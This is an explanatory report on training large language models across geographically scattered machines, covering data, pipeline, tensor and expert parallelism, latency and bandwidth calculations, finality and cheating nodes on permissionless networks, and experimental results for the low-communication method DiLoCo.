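# Decentralised compute networks for AI training: latency, finality and adversarial nodes as obstacles to frontier scale

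## How a large model is trained on many machines, and what changes when strangers own them

Decentralised training means training one AI model on computers in many places, which exchange data over the ordinary internet and often belong to different people. Companies normally train large language models, the kind behind chatbots, on thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) inside one building. Meta used 16,384 of them for its Llama 3 405B model, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Several start-ups are now trying to train such models on scattered machines, partly to use hardware that would otherwise go unused and partly to keep a handful of firms from owning the technology. It is an open question whether they can reach frontier scale, the amount of computation used to train the strongest models of the day. They face three obstacles: messages take time to travel, a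 result can stay open to dispute long after it arrives, and some participants may send false results.

### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus fixed rules for combining them with a text. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Software first splits the text into tokens, which average about four characters in English, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it.

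Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, divide a step into four phases. In the forward pass, text runs through the model's layers one after another, and the last layer gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is a single number for how badly those predictions missed the real text. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which holds one entry per weight: how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A chip's memory rarely has room for the whole batch of text, so the chip repeats both passes on smaller portions and adds up the gradients. Last comes the weight update, which in its simplest form is

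new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

where the learning rate is a small number that sets how far the weights move.

The gradient is a slope, and it holds only at the weights where the chip measured it. Each update moves the weights and changes the slope, so step 101 cannot properly begin until step 100 has ended. Each step, however, contains a great deal of work that machines can share. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, used batches of about 3.2 million tokens, which Avesani and colleagues put at 26 copies of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. Extra machines can therefore make each step faster or bigger, but they cannot run later steps ahead of time.

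### Four ways to split the work

Training a large model has to be split across many chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, and training needs four to ten times as much, while a single chip holds tens or at best hundreds of gigabytes. Avesani and colleagues roughly estimate that one GPU would need more than three years to train even a model of 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens.

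**Data parallelism** gives every chip a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each chip computes a gradient from its own share, but the update should reflect the whole batch. The chips therefore combine their gradients with an all-reduce, which sums or averages them position by position and returns the result to every chip. If three chips compute gradients of 2, 4 and 9 for the same weight, averaging leaves all three with 5. Every copy then makes the same update, so the copies stay identical.

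Chips usually combine large gradients by passing them around a ring. Each chip cuts its gradient into pieces and passes them to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes them on. When the totals are complete, they go round once more so that every chip receives them. Each chip sends slightly less than twice the size of the gradient, however many chips take part, whereas traffic would soon become unmanageable if every chip sent its whole gradient to every other chip. However, a longer ring needs more hops, one after another. A tree needs far fewer hops but congests the links near its root.

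Data parallelism requires this exchange only once per step, but the gradient is as large as the model. Avesani and colleagues use a small model with 128 million weights as their running example, and its gradient is 256 megabytes.

**Pipeline parallelism** places consecutive layers on different chips. Each chip sends its activations (the intermediate numbers its layers produce) to the next chip, which sends the corresponding gradients back. In the same small model, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction for every portion of 32 text sequences. Only neighbouring chips exchange data, which keeps the total down. But each chip sits idle until its input arrives, so engineers use smaller portions to shorten the wait.

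**Tensor parallelism** splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips have to merge their partial results before the layer can finish. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With the example model on eight GPUs, a 50-megabyte all-reduce is needed every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the traffic from training models with 39 to 145 billion weights using tensor, pipeline and data parallelism together, and found that tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of it.

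**Expert parallelism** applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a small gate network routes each token to one or a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so every chip may have to exchange data with every other chip, once before each expert layer and once after it. The backward pass repeats both exchanges. The gate picks experts as the text comes in, so nobody can know the exact traffic pattern in advance. According to *HybridEP* (2025), the volume and frequency of these exchanges have kept expert parallelism almost entirely inside high-performance clusters.

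Large training runs mix these methods. Llama 3 405B was trained with data, pipeline and tensor parallelism, plus a method that divides long texts between chips. DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly with pipeline and expert parallelism, and without tensor parallelism because its chips had slower links to one another.

### Why the chips sit in one building

Latency and bandwidth both matter here. Latency is the delay before the first byte of a message arrives, however small the message, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Doubling a link's bandwidth halves the time needed to push a large gradient through it but does not reduce the latency.

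Cluster designers give the heaviest traffic the fastest links. Tensor parallelism runs within a server, where chips exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second. Pipeline and data parallelism can use the connections between servers, which carry tens of gigabytes per second. Latency in the cluster is a few microseconds. Over the internet, according to Avraham and colleagues, a participant can expect hundreds of megabits per second and delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. That is roughly a thousandth of the bandwidth between servers and ten thousand times the latency.

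Communication slows training even over fast links. Li and colleagues obtained production traces of five models training on 384 to 1,664 GPUs, and communication took up to 20% of each step's time for the least affected model and up to 55% for the most affected. Owners therefore try to shorten their cables. Microsoft calls the speed of light "a key bottleneck", and its *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a two-storey data centre near Atlanta where engineers can place racks above one another to shorten the cables between them.

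The other reason for training in a single building is that the chips work in lockstep. In ordinary data parallelism, no chip can update its weights until the all-reduce has finished, and the all-reduce cannot finish until the slowest chip, known as a straggler, has sent its results. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, says in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that if one part is slow, the rest of the GPUs sit idle. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) attributes the use of a single building directly to this constant exchange of updates. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, April 2026) still describes frontier training as traditionally dependent on identical chips in near-perfect synchronisation.

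### Three arrangements that share a name

People use "decentralised training" for at least three things. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* applies it to companies that spread a run over several of their own data centres. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, would call that "distributed" and keep "decentralised" for runs on hardware that a community provides with no central coordinator. This is an improvement, but it still groups networks that vet their members with networks that do not, and that difference matters most for the question of dishonest results.

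The simplest arrangement is a single owner with several sites. The need for power, land and building permits pushes companies towards it. Microsoft has linked its Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*, with fibre that carries only its own AI traffic. On a smaller scale, the cloud company WhiteFibre sells the use of two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, which *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) cites as a sign that the practice is spreading. Douillard's team at Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, on links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, by letting each site keep working without waiting for the others.

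Some models are trained over the internet by approved participants. The usual example is INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights from the start-up Prime Intellect. Up to 14 nodes on three continents took part, with 112 high-end GPUs between them. In this report, a node is one participant's machine, or group of machines, acting as a single member of the network. Each node trained its own copy of the model and synchronised with the others once every 38 minutes, according to Kryś and colleagues, rather than exchanging gradients at every step. Different organisations owned the hardware, but the organisers knew who the owners were.

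Anyone may join a permissionless network without approval. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example in the literature covered here, a training run for a model with 72 billion weights that rewarded participants through a blockchain called Bittensor. A validator, which is a node that scores or checks what other nodes submit, selected the contributions that entered the model in each round. Joining was still expensive, because the organisers expected every participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips.

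Agora, a system that Avraham and colleagues built at the start-up Pluralis Research, is harder to classify. Its developers describe it as permissionless, and it took in 330 nodes, most of them with consumer GPUs. Membership is open, but the company still controls entry through a gatekeeper program that verifies each newcomer's software and assigns the newcomer a part of the model.

Payment on a permissionless network usually rests on some machinery from cryptocurrency:

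- A blockchain is a ledger of which many computers keep copies, and to which they add entries in blocks, each containing a digital fingerprint of the block before. Anyone who wanted to change an old entry would have to rebuild every later block and persuade the rest of the network to accept the new version.
- A smart contract is a program that sits on a blockchain and that the network's computers run as written. It can hold money and release it when certain conditions come true, so that two strangers can make a deal without trusting each other or a bank.
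- A stake is an asset that a participant deposits in a smart contract as security for good behaviour. If the participant provably cheats, the network can destroy part of the deposit, a penalty known as slashing.

### Where each obstacle bites

Latency affects all three arrangements, but very unevenly. Light in glass fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A signal between Microsoft's two sites therefore needs at least 5.6 milliseconds each way, and more in practice, because cables do not run straight and every connection on the route adds delay. A round trip of 11 milliseconds is about seven times the interval between all-reduces in the tensor-parallel example above. Better equipment cannot reduce this minimum, so tensor parallelism has to stay within a site. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per step, so it can work over this distance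 if the link has enough bandwidth. Home connections also lack bandwidth. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a single exchange of full gradients for a model with billions of weights would take tens of minutes over a residential uplink, while a whole step in a data centre takes less than a second.

The internet adds jitter, which is unpredictable variation in how long a message or a computation takes. If 100 nodes synchronise together and each independently has a 1% chance of a bad delay, about 63% of synchronisations will have at least one straggler. A single owner with private fibre can keep jitter small, but approved participants on the public internet cannot. A permissionless network also has churn, meaning that nodes join and leave during the run, by choice or through failure.

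Finality is the point after which a submitted result can no longer be rejected or reversed. A network might accept a node's contribution at noon, mix it into the model at once, and give anyone an hour to dispute it. If somebody shows at 12:50 that the contribution was false, every other node has already spent fifty minutes training a model that contains it. The network must then either keep the error or discard fifty minutes of work.

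The term "finality" comes from blockchains, where it has a narrower meaning. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a block becomes final once the holders of at least 66% of the staked currency have voted for it, according to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The vote settles what the ledger contains, but not whether a gradient mentioned in it came from honest computation, so a payment record can be final while the training result behind it is still in doubt. A single owner rarely has this problem, since it can accept its own machines' results on arrival and return to a saved copy of the model if a chip turns out to be faulty. Organisers who have vetted their participants can do much the same. In a permissionless network that checks results after the fact, the delay before a result is final is part of the design.

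The remaining obstacle is the adversarial node. Computer scientists call a node Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through fault or malice. This broad term is useful because an overheating chip and a saboteur can produce the same wrong numbers. In the simplest case, a node that earns a reward for each gradient could skip the computation, send a copy of another node's gradient or plausible-looking numbers, and collect the money while using its GPUs for something else. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, argues that paying for computation inherently creates this temptation and that volunteers alone will never supply enough hardware, which would leave open networks no way to avoid it. A single owner must handle faults but has no reason to cheat itself. Approved participants could cheat, or an intruder could take over their machines,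 but they have reputations to protect and the organisers can expel them. In a permissionless network, an expelled participant may return under a new identity unless joining costs something, and requiring a stake is one way to impose that cost.

Reducing one of these obstacles can also make another worse. If a permissionless network checks every contribution before using it, all the nodes wait longer at each synchronisation. If it uses contributions first and checks them later, the nodes avoid that wait, but the network may have to undo work that relied on a bad contribution.

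## What calculation shows about delay and bandwidth

Nobody has yet trained a frontier-scale model over the internet, so many claims about whether it could work rest on calculations of how many bytes a method sends, how often, and over what kind of link. Engineers usually start by estimating the time a message takes as a fixed latency plus its size divided by the bandwidth. This simple estimate is enough to show why some ways of splitting a model are unworkable over long distances and others are only slow.

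### The time of one all-reduce

Suppose N nodes form a ring and want to average a gradient of S bytes. Each link has latency L and carries B bytes per second. Each piece of the gradient holds S/N bytes, so passing it to a neighbour takes L + S/(N × B). Summing takes N − 1 hops and handing round the totals another N − 1, with all the nodes sending at once. That gives

time = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B + 2(N − 1) × L

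The bandwidth term hardly depends on the number of nodes, but the latency term grows with every node that joins.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a counting argument to show that reordering the messages cannot shrink the bandwidth term. Suppose N chips each hold one number, every chip needs the sum, and each message carries one partial sum. At least N − 1 messages must pass before any chip can hold the full total, and the other N − 1 chips must then each receive at least one more. The minimum is therefore 2(N − 1) messages, which is exactly what the ring uses.

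The two terms are equal when a piece takes as long to transmit as the latency, that is, when S = N × B × L. For 100 nodes with 100-megabit connections and 50 milliseconds of latency, S is then about 62 megabytes. The gradient of a model with a billion weights is far larger, at 2 gigabytes with two bytes per weight, so the bandwidth term is 317 seconds and the latency term is 10.

Compression makes latency a larger share of the total time. If the nodes shrank that gradient a hundredfold, the total would fall from 327 seconds to 13, a gain of only 25 times, because the 10 seconds of latency would remain. *SignMuon* (2026) uses the same cost model to explain why sending fewer bytes may not necessarily save time in proportion.

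Nodes can also reduce the latency term by exchanging data in pairs instead of around a ring. This method, recursive doubling, matches each node with partners at ever greater distances and needs only 2 × log₂ N hops. For 1,024 nodes at 50 milliseconds a hop, latency is 1 second, compared with 102 seconds for the ring. In *SHORTCUT*, Hammer, Juerss and Schmid (2025) simulated 16 GPUs whose cables physically form a ring. Messages between distant partners had to share links, however, and the ring algorithm was faster at every message size from a kilobyte to a gigabyte. Internet nodes can address each other directly, so recursive doubling should suit them better, but it does not reduce the bandwidth term.

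### Tensor parallelism: too many waits

The scheme that *Megatron-LM* (2019) introduced for splitting each layer across several nodes uses four all-reduces per layer. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 in a single forward and backward pass, and each must finish before the arithmetic that follows it can start.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put an all-reduce among the eight GPUs of one server at about 10 microseconds when the message is small. At that speed, waiting for the 320 exchanges takes about 3 milliseconds in total, compared with 16 seconds if each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, however much bandwidth the nodes have.

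Even 16 seconds is an underestimate, because it allows only one 50-millisecond delay per all-reduce. A ring of eight nodes needs 14 hops, which would bring the waiting to almost four minutes. The estimate also excludes the time needed to send the data. The small model in the previous section exchanged 50 megabytes at a time, which takes at least 4 seconds on a 100-megabit line, so 320 such exchanges would need more than 21 minutes.

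More hardware would not make the method workable. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, adding GPUs and links still speeds up a cluster limited by bandwidth, though each GPU spends more of its time idle. If latency limits the cluster, extra GPUs do not speed it up.

### Data parallelism: too many bytes

Data parallelism synchronises only once per training step, so latency matters much less. The problem is the amount of data the nodes send. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI worked through the extreme case of training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second.

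At 32 bits per weight, the gradient is about 21 trillion bits. Under the ring formula, each node has to send roughly twice that, which takes about 8 days. DeepSeek-V3's training run used 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, or about 235,000 updates. At 8 days per update, the run would take about 5,000 years. Latency would add very little to this. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop would add 100 seconds to each 8-day exchange.

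The same calculation can be reversed to find the largest model that such a connection could synchronise within ten minutes. Epoch AI puts it at about 600 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as DeepSeek-V3 has.

The 5,000-year figure is a measure of how much a better method has to save, not a forecast. Nobody proposes to train this way, and a full copy of the model at 32 bits takes up 2.7 terabytes, more than any home GPU could hold. To bring 8 days down to ten minutes, a better method would have to cut the traffic about 1,200-fold.

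### Why waiting gets worse with numbers

These calculations all treat latency and bandwidth as constants. *MLSYSIM* (2026), which presents a set of cost models for machine-learning hardware, does the same and warns that congestion on real networks comes and goes. On the internet, a message that normally takes 50 milliseconds sometimes takes several seconds, and a synchronised training step takes as long as its slowest node.

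Rare stalls add up as the number of nodes grows. If each of N nodes independently stalls in 0.1% of steps, the chance that no node stalls in a given step is 0.999 to the power N, which is 98% for 20 nodes and 37% for 1,000.

That calculation gives the frequency of delays but not their length. A common assumption is that delays follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few last several times the average. With N nodes running, the first is then expected to finish after 1/N of the average delay, the next after another 1/(N − 1), and so on until the last node, which takes one more full average delay. The expected wait for the slowest node is therefore the average delay multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, a sum close to the natural logarithm of N plus 0.58.

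| Nodes | Steps with no stall, at 0.1% per node | Expected longest delay, if the average is 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 3.6 seconds |
| 100 | 90% | 5.2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 37% | 7.5 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 9.8 seconds |

Clean steps nearly disappear as the network grows (middle column), but going from 20 nodes to 1,000 only doubles the wait (right-hand column). This slow growth depends heavily on the exponential assumption. If very long delays are more common than that assumption allows, the wait can grow like a power of N. If it grew like the square root of N, for instance, the same fifty-fold increase in nodes would make the wait about seven times as long. Stalls are also not always independent, since one broken cable can cut off a whole city. To find out which pattern holds, failure records from real clusters are a better guide than any formula.

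A node that is always slow does more harm than an occasional stall. In a ring, every piece of the gradient crosses every link, so B in the formula is the bandwidth of the slowest link. If 99 nodes have fast fibre and one has a poor home line, all 100 synchronise at the speed of the home line.

### Synchronising less often

The obvious remedy is for each node to take many local steps before it synchronises. If a step takes t seconds, a synchronisation takes T, and a node takes H steps in between, the share of time spent computing is

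H × t / (H × t + T)

According to Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1, the run with 10 billion weights, computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7, so it spent about 84% of that time computing.

Running 500 local steps per round, a number popularised by Google's DiLoCo method, cuts the communication time in the 5,000-year example to a little over ten years. Sending 4 bits per weight instead of 32 would reduce it to about 16 months, which is still too long for a commercial model.

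Local steps also reduce the time lost to jitter. Suppose 1,000 nodes each suffer an exponential delay averaging one second at every step. If they synchronise at every step, they wait an average of 7.5 seconds each time for the slowest node, or 750 seconds over 100 steps. If each node runs the 100 steps before synchronising, its long and short delays largely average out. The typical node then loses 100 seconds in total, and the slowest loses about 136. This only works for random delays. A machine that runs at half the speed of the others still takes twice as long to finish 100 steps, unless the network gives it less work.

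Epoch AI calculates that communication takes more time relative to computation as models grow. Suppose a model is n times larger and is trained on n times as much data in the same number of days. It needs n² times as much computation, and so a network n² times as powerful, but the batch can grow only by a factor of about n to the power 0.3. The computing time between synchronisations therefore shrinks by a factor of about n to the power 0.7, while each synchronisation takes n times longer. For a model ten times larger, the ratio of communication time to computing time is about 50 times higher. The nodes would have to offset this with more local steps, stronger compression or faster connections.

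### Why wider models can suit slow links

In pipeline parallelism, by contrast, computation grows faster than communication as the model's layers get wider. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices the ordinary way takes on the order of n³ operations, but the result that one node passes to the next has only n² entries. In a language model with a fixed amount of text per portion, doubling the width of the layers roughly quadruples the arithmetic and doubles the traffic, so the ratio of communication to computation falls by about half.

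They tested the idea on V100 GPUs, chips from 2017, by placing twelve layers on twelve servers joined by 500-megabit links and adding artificial delay. The table gives the share of time the GPUs were busy.

| Added round-trip delay | Small layers (BERT base) | Layers 4,096 wide | Layers 12,288 wide (GPT-3 size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 32% | 82% |
| 50 milliseconds | 5% | 20% | 70% |
| 100 milliseconds | 3% | 15% | 60% |
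| 200 milliseconds | 2% | 10% | 49% |

A GPT-3-sized layer kept its GPU busy most of the time even at 100 milliseconds, roughly the round trip between continents. The small layers were useless at that delay. With this kind of splitting, a bigger model is therefore easier to train over a slow network, provided the extra size comes from wider layers.

Some of the law's limits appear in the same paper. A faster chip finishes its arithmetic sooner but has to send just as much data. When Ryabinin and colleagues trained over a public cloud network with compressed traffic, modest T4 GPUs reached 92% of their best possible speed, while the much faster A100s reached only 66%. Today's data-centre chips are faster still and would need even wider layers or better links.

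Pipelines usually still need an all-reduce, because several nodes hold the same layers and have to average their gradients. The size of those gradients grows with the square of the layer width. Large batches keep the averaging time small relative to the computation time. With GPT-3-sized layers and a batch of 6,250 text sequences, the computation took 168 minutes and the averaging about 7.

In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Long argues that pipelines could already train models with trillions of weights if the models were made very deep. Extra layers let more nodes take part without changing the ratio of traffic to arithmetic on each node, but they also lengthen the pipeline, so nodes spend more time waiting. In a basic pipeline with P stages and m portions of text, the nodes sit idle for a share (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time. With a hundred stages, they are idle about half the time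 if there are a hundred portions, and 9% of the time if there are a thousand. Newer schedules can fill nearly all of the gaps but need more memory. Long also concedes that it is unclear how extreme depth would affect the quality of the model.

### The same sums with dedicated fibre

Distance seems a much smaller obstacle when one company owns the sites and the cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts from 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre ring joins them. The sites hold about 3.7 million GPUs and train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights, using data parallelism between sites and all other forms of parallelism within them.

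Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring. Links of 6 petabits per second (6 million gigabits) between neighbouring sites would carry the gradient, at 16 bits per weight, in about 190 milliseconds. If the sites sent data both ways round the ring at once, each synchronisation would take roughly 220 milliseconds. Each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process, so the run would last less than 5% longer than at a single site, even if no communication overlapped with computation. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

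Each link in this design carries 100 million times as much as the 60-megabit home line, or about 600 times as much per GPU when divided among the roughly 160,000 GPUs at each site. The rest of the advantage comes from pooling. A site first adds up its own GPUs' gradients over fast local links, so only one combined gradient has to leave the site. A volunteer with a single GPU must send a whole gradient for one chip's work.

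The weakest point in the design is the batch size. Beyond a certain size, a larger batch barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolates from smaller experiments to estimate this limit at 1.1 billion tokens for this run, but DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was 63 million tokens. If the 10-gigawatt run were limited to that size, it would need about 32 million updates, and to finish in 100 days it would have to process each batch in 0.27 seconds. A synchronisation of 0.22 seconds would then take almost as long as the computation. More fibre could shorten most of the synchronisation, but not the 24 milliseconds the signal spends travelling.

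Operators are already building links on this scale. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network layer that joins data-centre regions with 16 to 48 petabits per second per pair, several times what Epoch AI's design requires. Prometheus itself, a one-gigawatt cluster, will spread tens of thousands of GPUs over several buildings in one region. The local networks can typically send about 4.5 times as much traffic as the layer connecting the buildings can take, so engineers have to keep most traffic local. Long cables also need switches with large memories, because after a receiving switch signals the sender to pause, data keeps arriving until the signal reaches the sender and everything already in transit has arrived. At 800 gigabits per second over 100 kilometres, the switch has to store about 100 megabytes for each port.

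The industry calls such links "scale-across". Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, use the term for Meta's multi-site clusters and say that Meta has also built regional backbones for longer distances. WhiteFiber's 83-kilometre link carries 136 terabits per second with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), an advertisement from one of the firms that built the link. The latency is plausible, because light in fibre needs 0.83 milliseconds for the round trip. Cooling limits, as well as power shortages, now push clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips beyond a single data centre, according to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

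### A limit that applies even inside one building

Even with perfect links between sites, the size of a training run would be limited. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, estimates this limit for a three-month run on 2024 hardware. Efficiency starts to fall beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications). At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, the run reaches a "latency wall" that adding GPUs cannot overcome.

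Efficiency falls because the square-cube law applies in reverse. A larger model needs many more chips to finish training on time, and each chip gets a smaller slice of every matrix. Smaller slices require less arithmetic per unit of data moved, so the chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data.

The wall follows from a short calculation. A model with N weights needs about 20N tokens of training data, by a widely used rule of thumb. With batches of B tokens that makes 20N/B steps, which have to fit into the training time. Each step runs through all the layers forward and back, with at least four matrix multiplications per layer one after another, and each of these takes some minimum time. Hence

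N ≤ training time × B / (80 × layers × minimum time)

A three-month training run with 4 million tokens per batch, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds can train a model of at most about 400 trillion weights. If the tensor-parallel exchanges ran over the internet, with a latency of 50 milliseconds, the limit would fall to about 65 billion weights, even with unlimited bandwidth. Training a model of that size takes about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model.

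These ceilings are uncertain because the amount of computation depends on the square of N, so a tenfold error in the batch size changes the answer a hundredfold. Epoch AI's own 10-gigawatt run, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is above the point where efficiency starts to fall in its other calculation. The two calculations differ mainly in how large they assume batches can grow. With a more optimistic rule for batch size, Epoch AI finds that efficiency doesn't fall until about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

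The wall also applies only to training in which every step starts from the result of the one before. Nodes that take local steps don't meet this condition, since each works from weights that have drifted from the others'. The formulas can estimate the communication time that local steps save, but they count every step as equally useful. If 500 local steps improve a model only half as much as 500 synchronised ones, the ten years of communication in the DeepSeek example become twenty. Researchers can only find out how much a model loses when it synchronises less often by training it both ways.

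## What controlled experiments show about synchronising less often

Most comparisons start from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. In this method, nodes train separately for tens or hundreds of steps before they exchange anything. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues adapted it from federated learning, a set of techniques for training one model on many scattered devices. Researchers have since compared it with ordinary data parallelism on models of up to 10 billion weights, and have built versions that send far less data.

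### How DiLoCo works

Every round begins with all the nodes holding the same weights, θ. Node i trains on its own share of the text for H local steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ. It then subtracts its new weights from the old ones. This difference is its pseudo-gradient, so called because the nodes use it as if it were a gradient, although it sums up H steps of movement. The k nodes average their pseudo-gradients:

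Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

Each node then makes the same update to the old weights:

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

OuterOpt, the outer optimiser, turns the average pseudo-gradient, Δ, into an update. If it only subtracted Δ, the nodes would end up with the average of their weights. Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and three nodes move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02, their average is 0.06, and the new weight would be 0.94.

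Plain averaging worked poorly in the 2023 tests, so DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total m of past averages:

m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

With typical values of β = 0.9 and an outer learning rate α of 0.4, the first round in the example would move the weight by 0.046. If the average stayed at 0.06 every round, the moves would grow towards 0.24, four times the average. If it kept changing sign, the moves would largely cancel. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that keep the same direction from round to round.

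The local steps use AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which sets a separate step size for each weight from running averages of its past gradients. These averages stay on the node, so a synchronisation moves no more data than one exchange of gradients in data parallelism. Each node needs more memory than in data parallelism, however, because it stores five numbers per weight instead of three. At four bytes each, the five numbers take up 200 gigabytes for a model with 10 billion weights. The node can keep some of them in ordinary memory while the GPU works.

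### The first test

The main model in the 2023 paper had only 150 million weights. Douillard's team trained it in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text, and then for another 64,000 steps on eight nodes that synchronised every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 15 means the model is roughly as unsure of the next token as if 15 candidates were equally likely.

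| Training after the first 24,000 steps | Text and computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data parallelism, batches eight times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight nodes | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One node, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo became popular because its eight nodes beat data parallelism with very large batches while synchronising 500 times less often. But the run in the last row, a long series of ordinary steps, used the same amount of text and computation as DiLoCo and did better still. Whether the large-batch run or the longer run is the proper baseline depends on whether time or computation is scarce.

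Synchronising every 1,000 local steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 nodes to 64, each doing as much work as before, perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. The 64 nodes had processed about 2 trillion tokens between them, far more than such a small model can make good use of, so it is unclear how much the extra nodes limited the gain and how much the model did.

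### Larger models and better baselines

To isolate the effect of splitting the work, researchers have to keep the total amount of training text fixed. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) at Google did so in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, which tested nine model sizes with about 20 tokens per weight and 30 local steps per round. For models of up to 2.4 billion weights, they searched for the best learning rate and batch size separately for each method. For the two largest models, they predicted good settings from the results for the smaller models. The table gives the loss for ordinary data parallelism and DiLoCo's difference from it, so a minus sign means DiLoCo did better.

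| Weights | Data parallelism | DiLoCo, 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | −0.003 | +0.023 | +0.069 | +0.136 |
| 550 million | 2.653 | −0.008 | +0.004 | +0.020 | +0.045 |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.009 | −0.003 | +0.006 | +0.025 |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.005 | −0.004 | +0.006 | not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.004 | −0.004 | +0.006 | not tested |

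A small gap in loss can be equivalent to a lot of computation. In the data-parallel runs, doubling the computation lowered the loss by about 3.2%. At that rate, the 0.3% gap with four nodes at 10 billion weights is equivalent to about 6% of the training computation, and the 1.1% gap with eight nodes at 2.4 billion weights is equivalent to about 25%.

DiLoCo outperformed data parallelism even with one node, where it saves no communication. That gain must come from the outer momentum, so the two-node runs' good results are also partly due to a better optimiser. One-node DiLoCo is a fairer baseline for measuring the performance penalty of training across distant nodes, and the penalty for each added node looks slightly larger against it than against data parallelism.

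Charles and colleagues stress that DiLoCo improves relative to data parallelism as models grow. The table supports this up to 2.4 billion weights, most clearly for eight nodes. Between 2.4 billion and 10 billion weights, the gap between four-node DiLoCo and data parallelism stays at 0.006. The settings for the two largest models were predictions, so the gap may be real or may only reflect slightly worse tuning.

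All of these runs used 30 local steps between synchronisations, far fewer than the 500 in the original test. In further runs with up to 300 steps, loss rose gradually as synchronisation became less frequent, but it rose less for larger models, which most need long rounds.

### What 10,000 nodes might cost

From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight costs about as much as having 1.5 times less computation. The joint formula that Charles's team fitted to all their DiLoCo runs gives nearly the same answer. For N weights and M nodes, it is

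loss ≈ 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

Going from one node to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, an increase of 2.4%. With 20 tokens per weight, computation grows with the square of the number of weights, so loss is proportional to computation to the power −0.049. Making up the 2.4% therefore takes about 1.6 times as much computation.

Epoch AI then extends the pattern to 10,000 nodes. Going from one node to eight takes three doublings, and going from one to 10,000 takes about 13.3. If every three doublings multiply the computation needed by 1.5, the increase is 1.5 to the power 4.4, so a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

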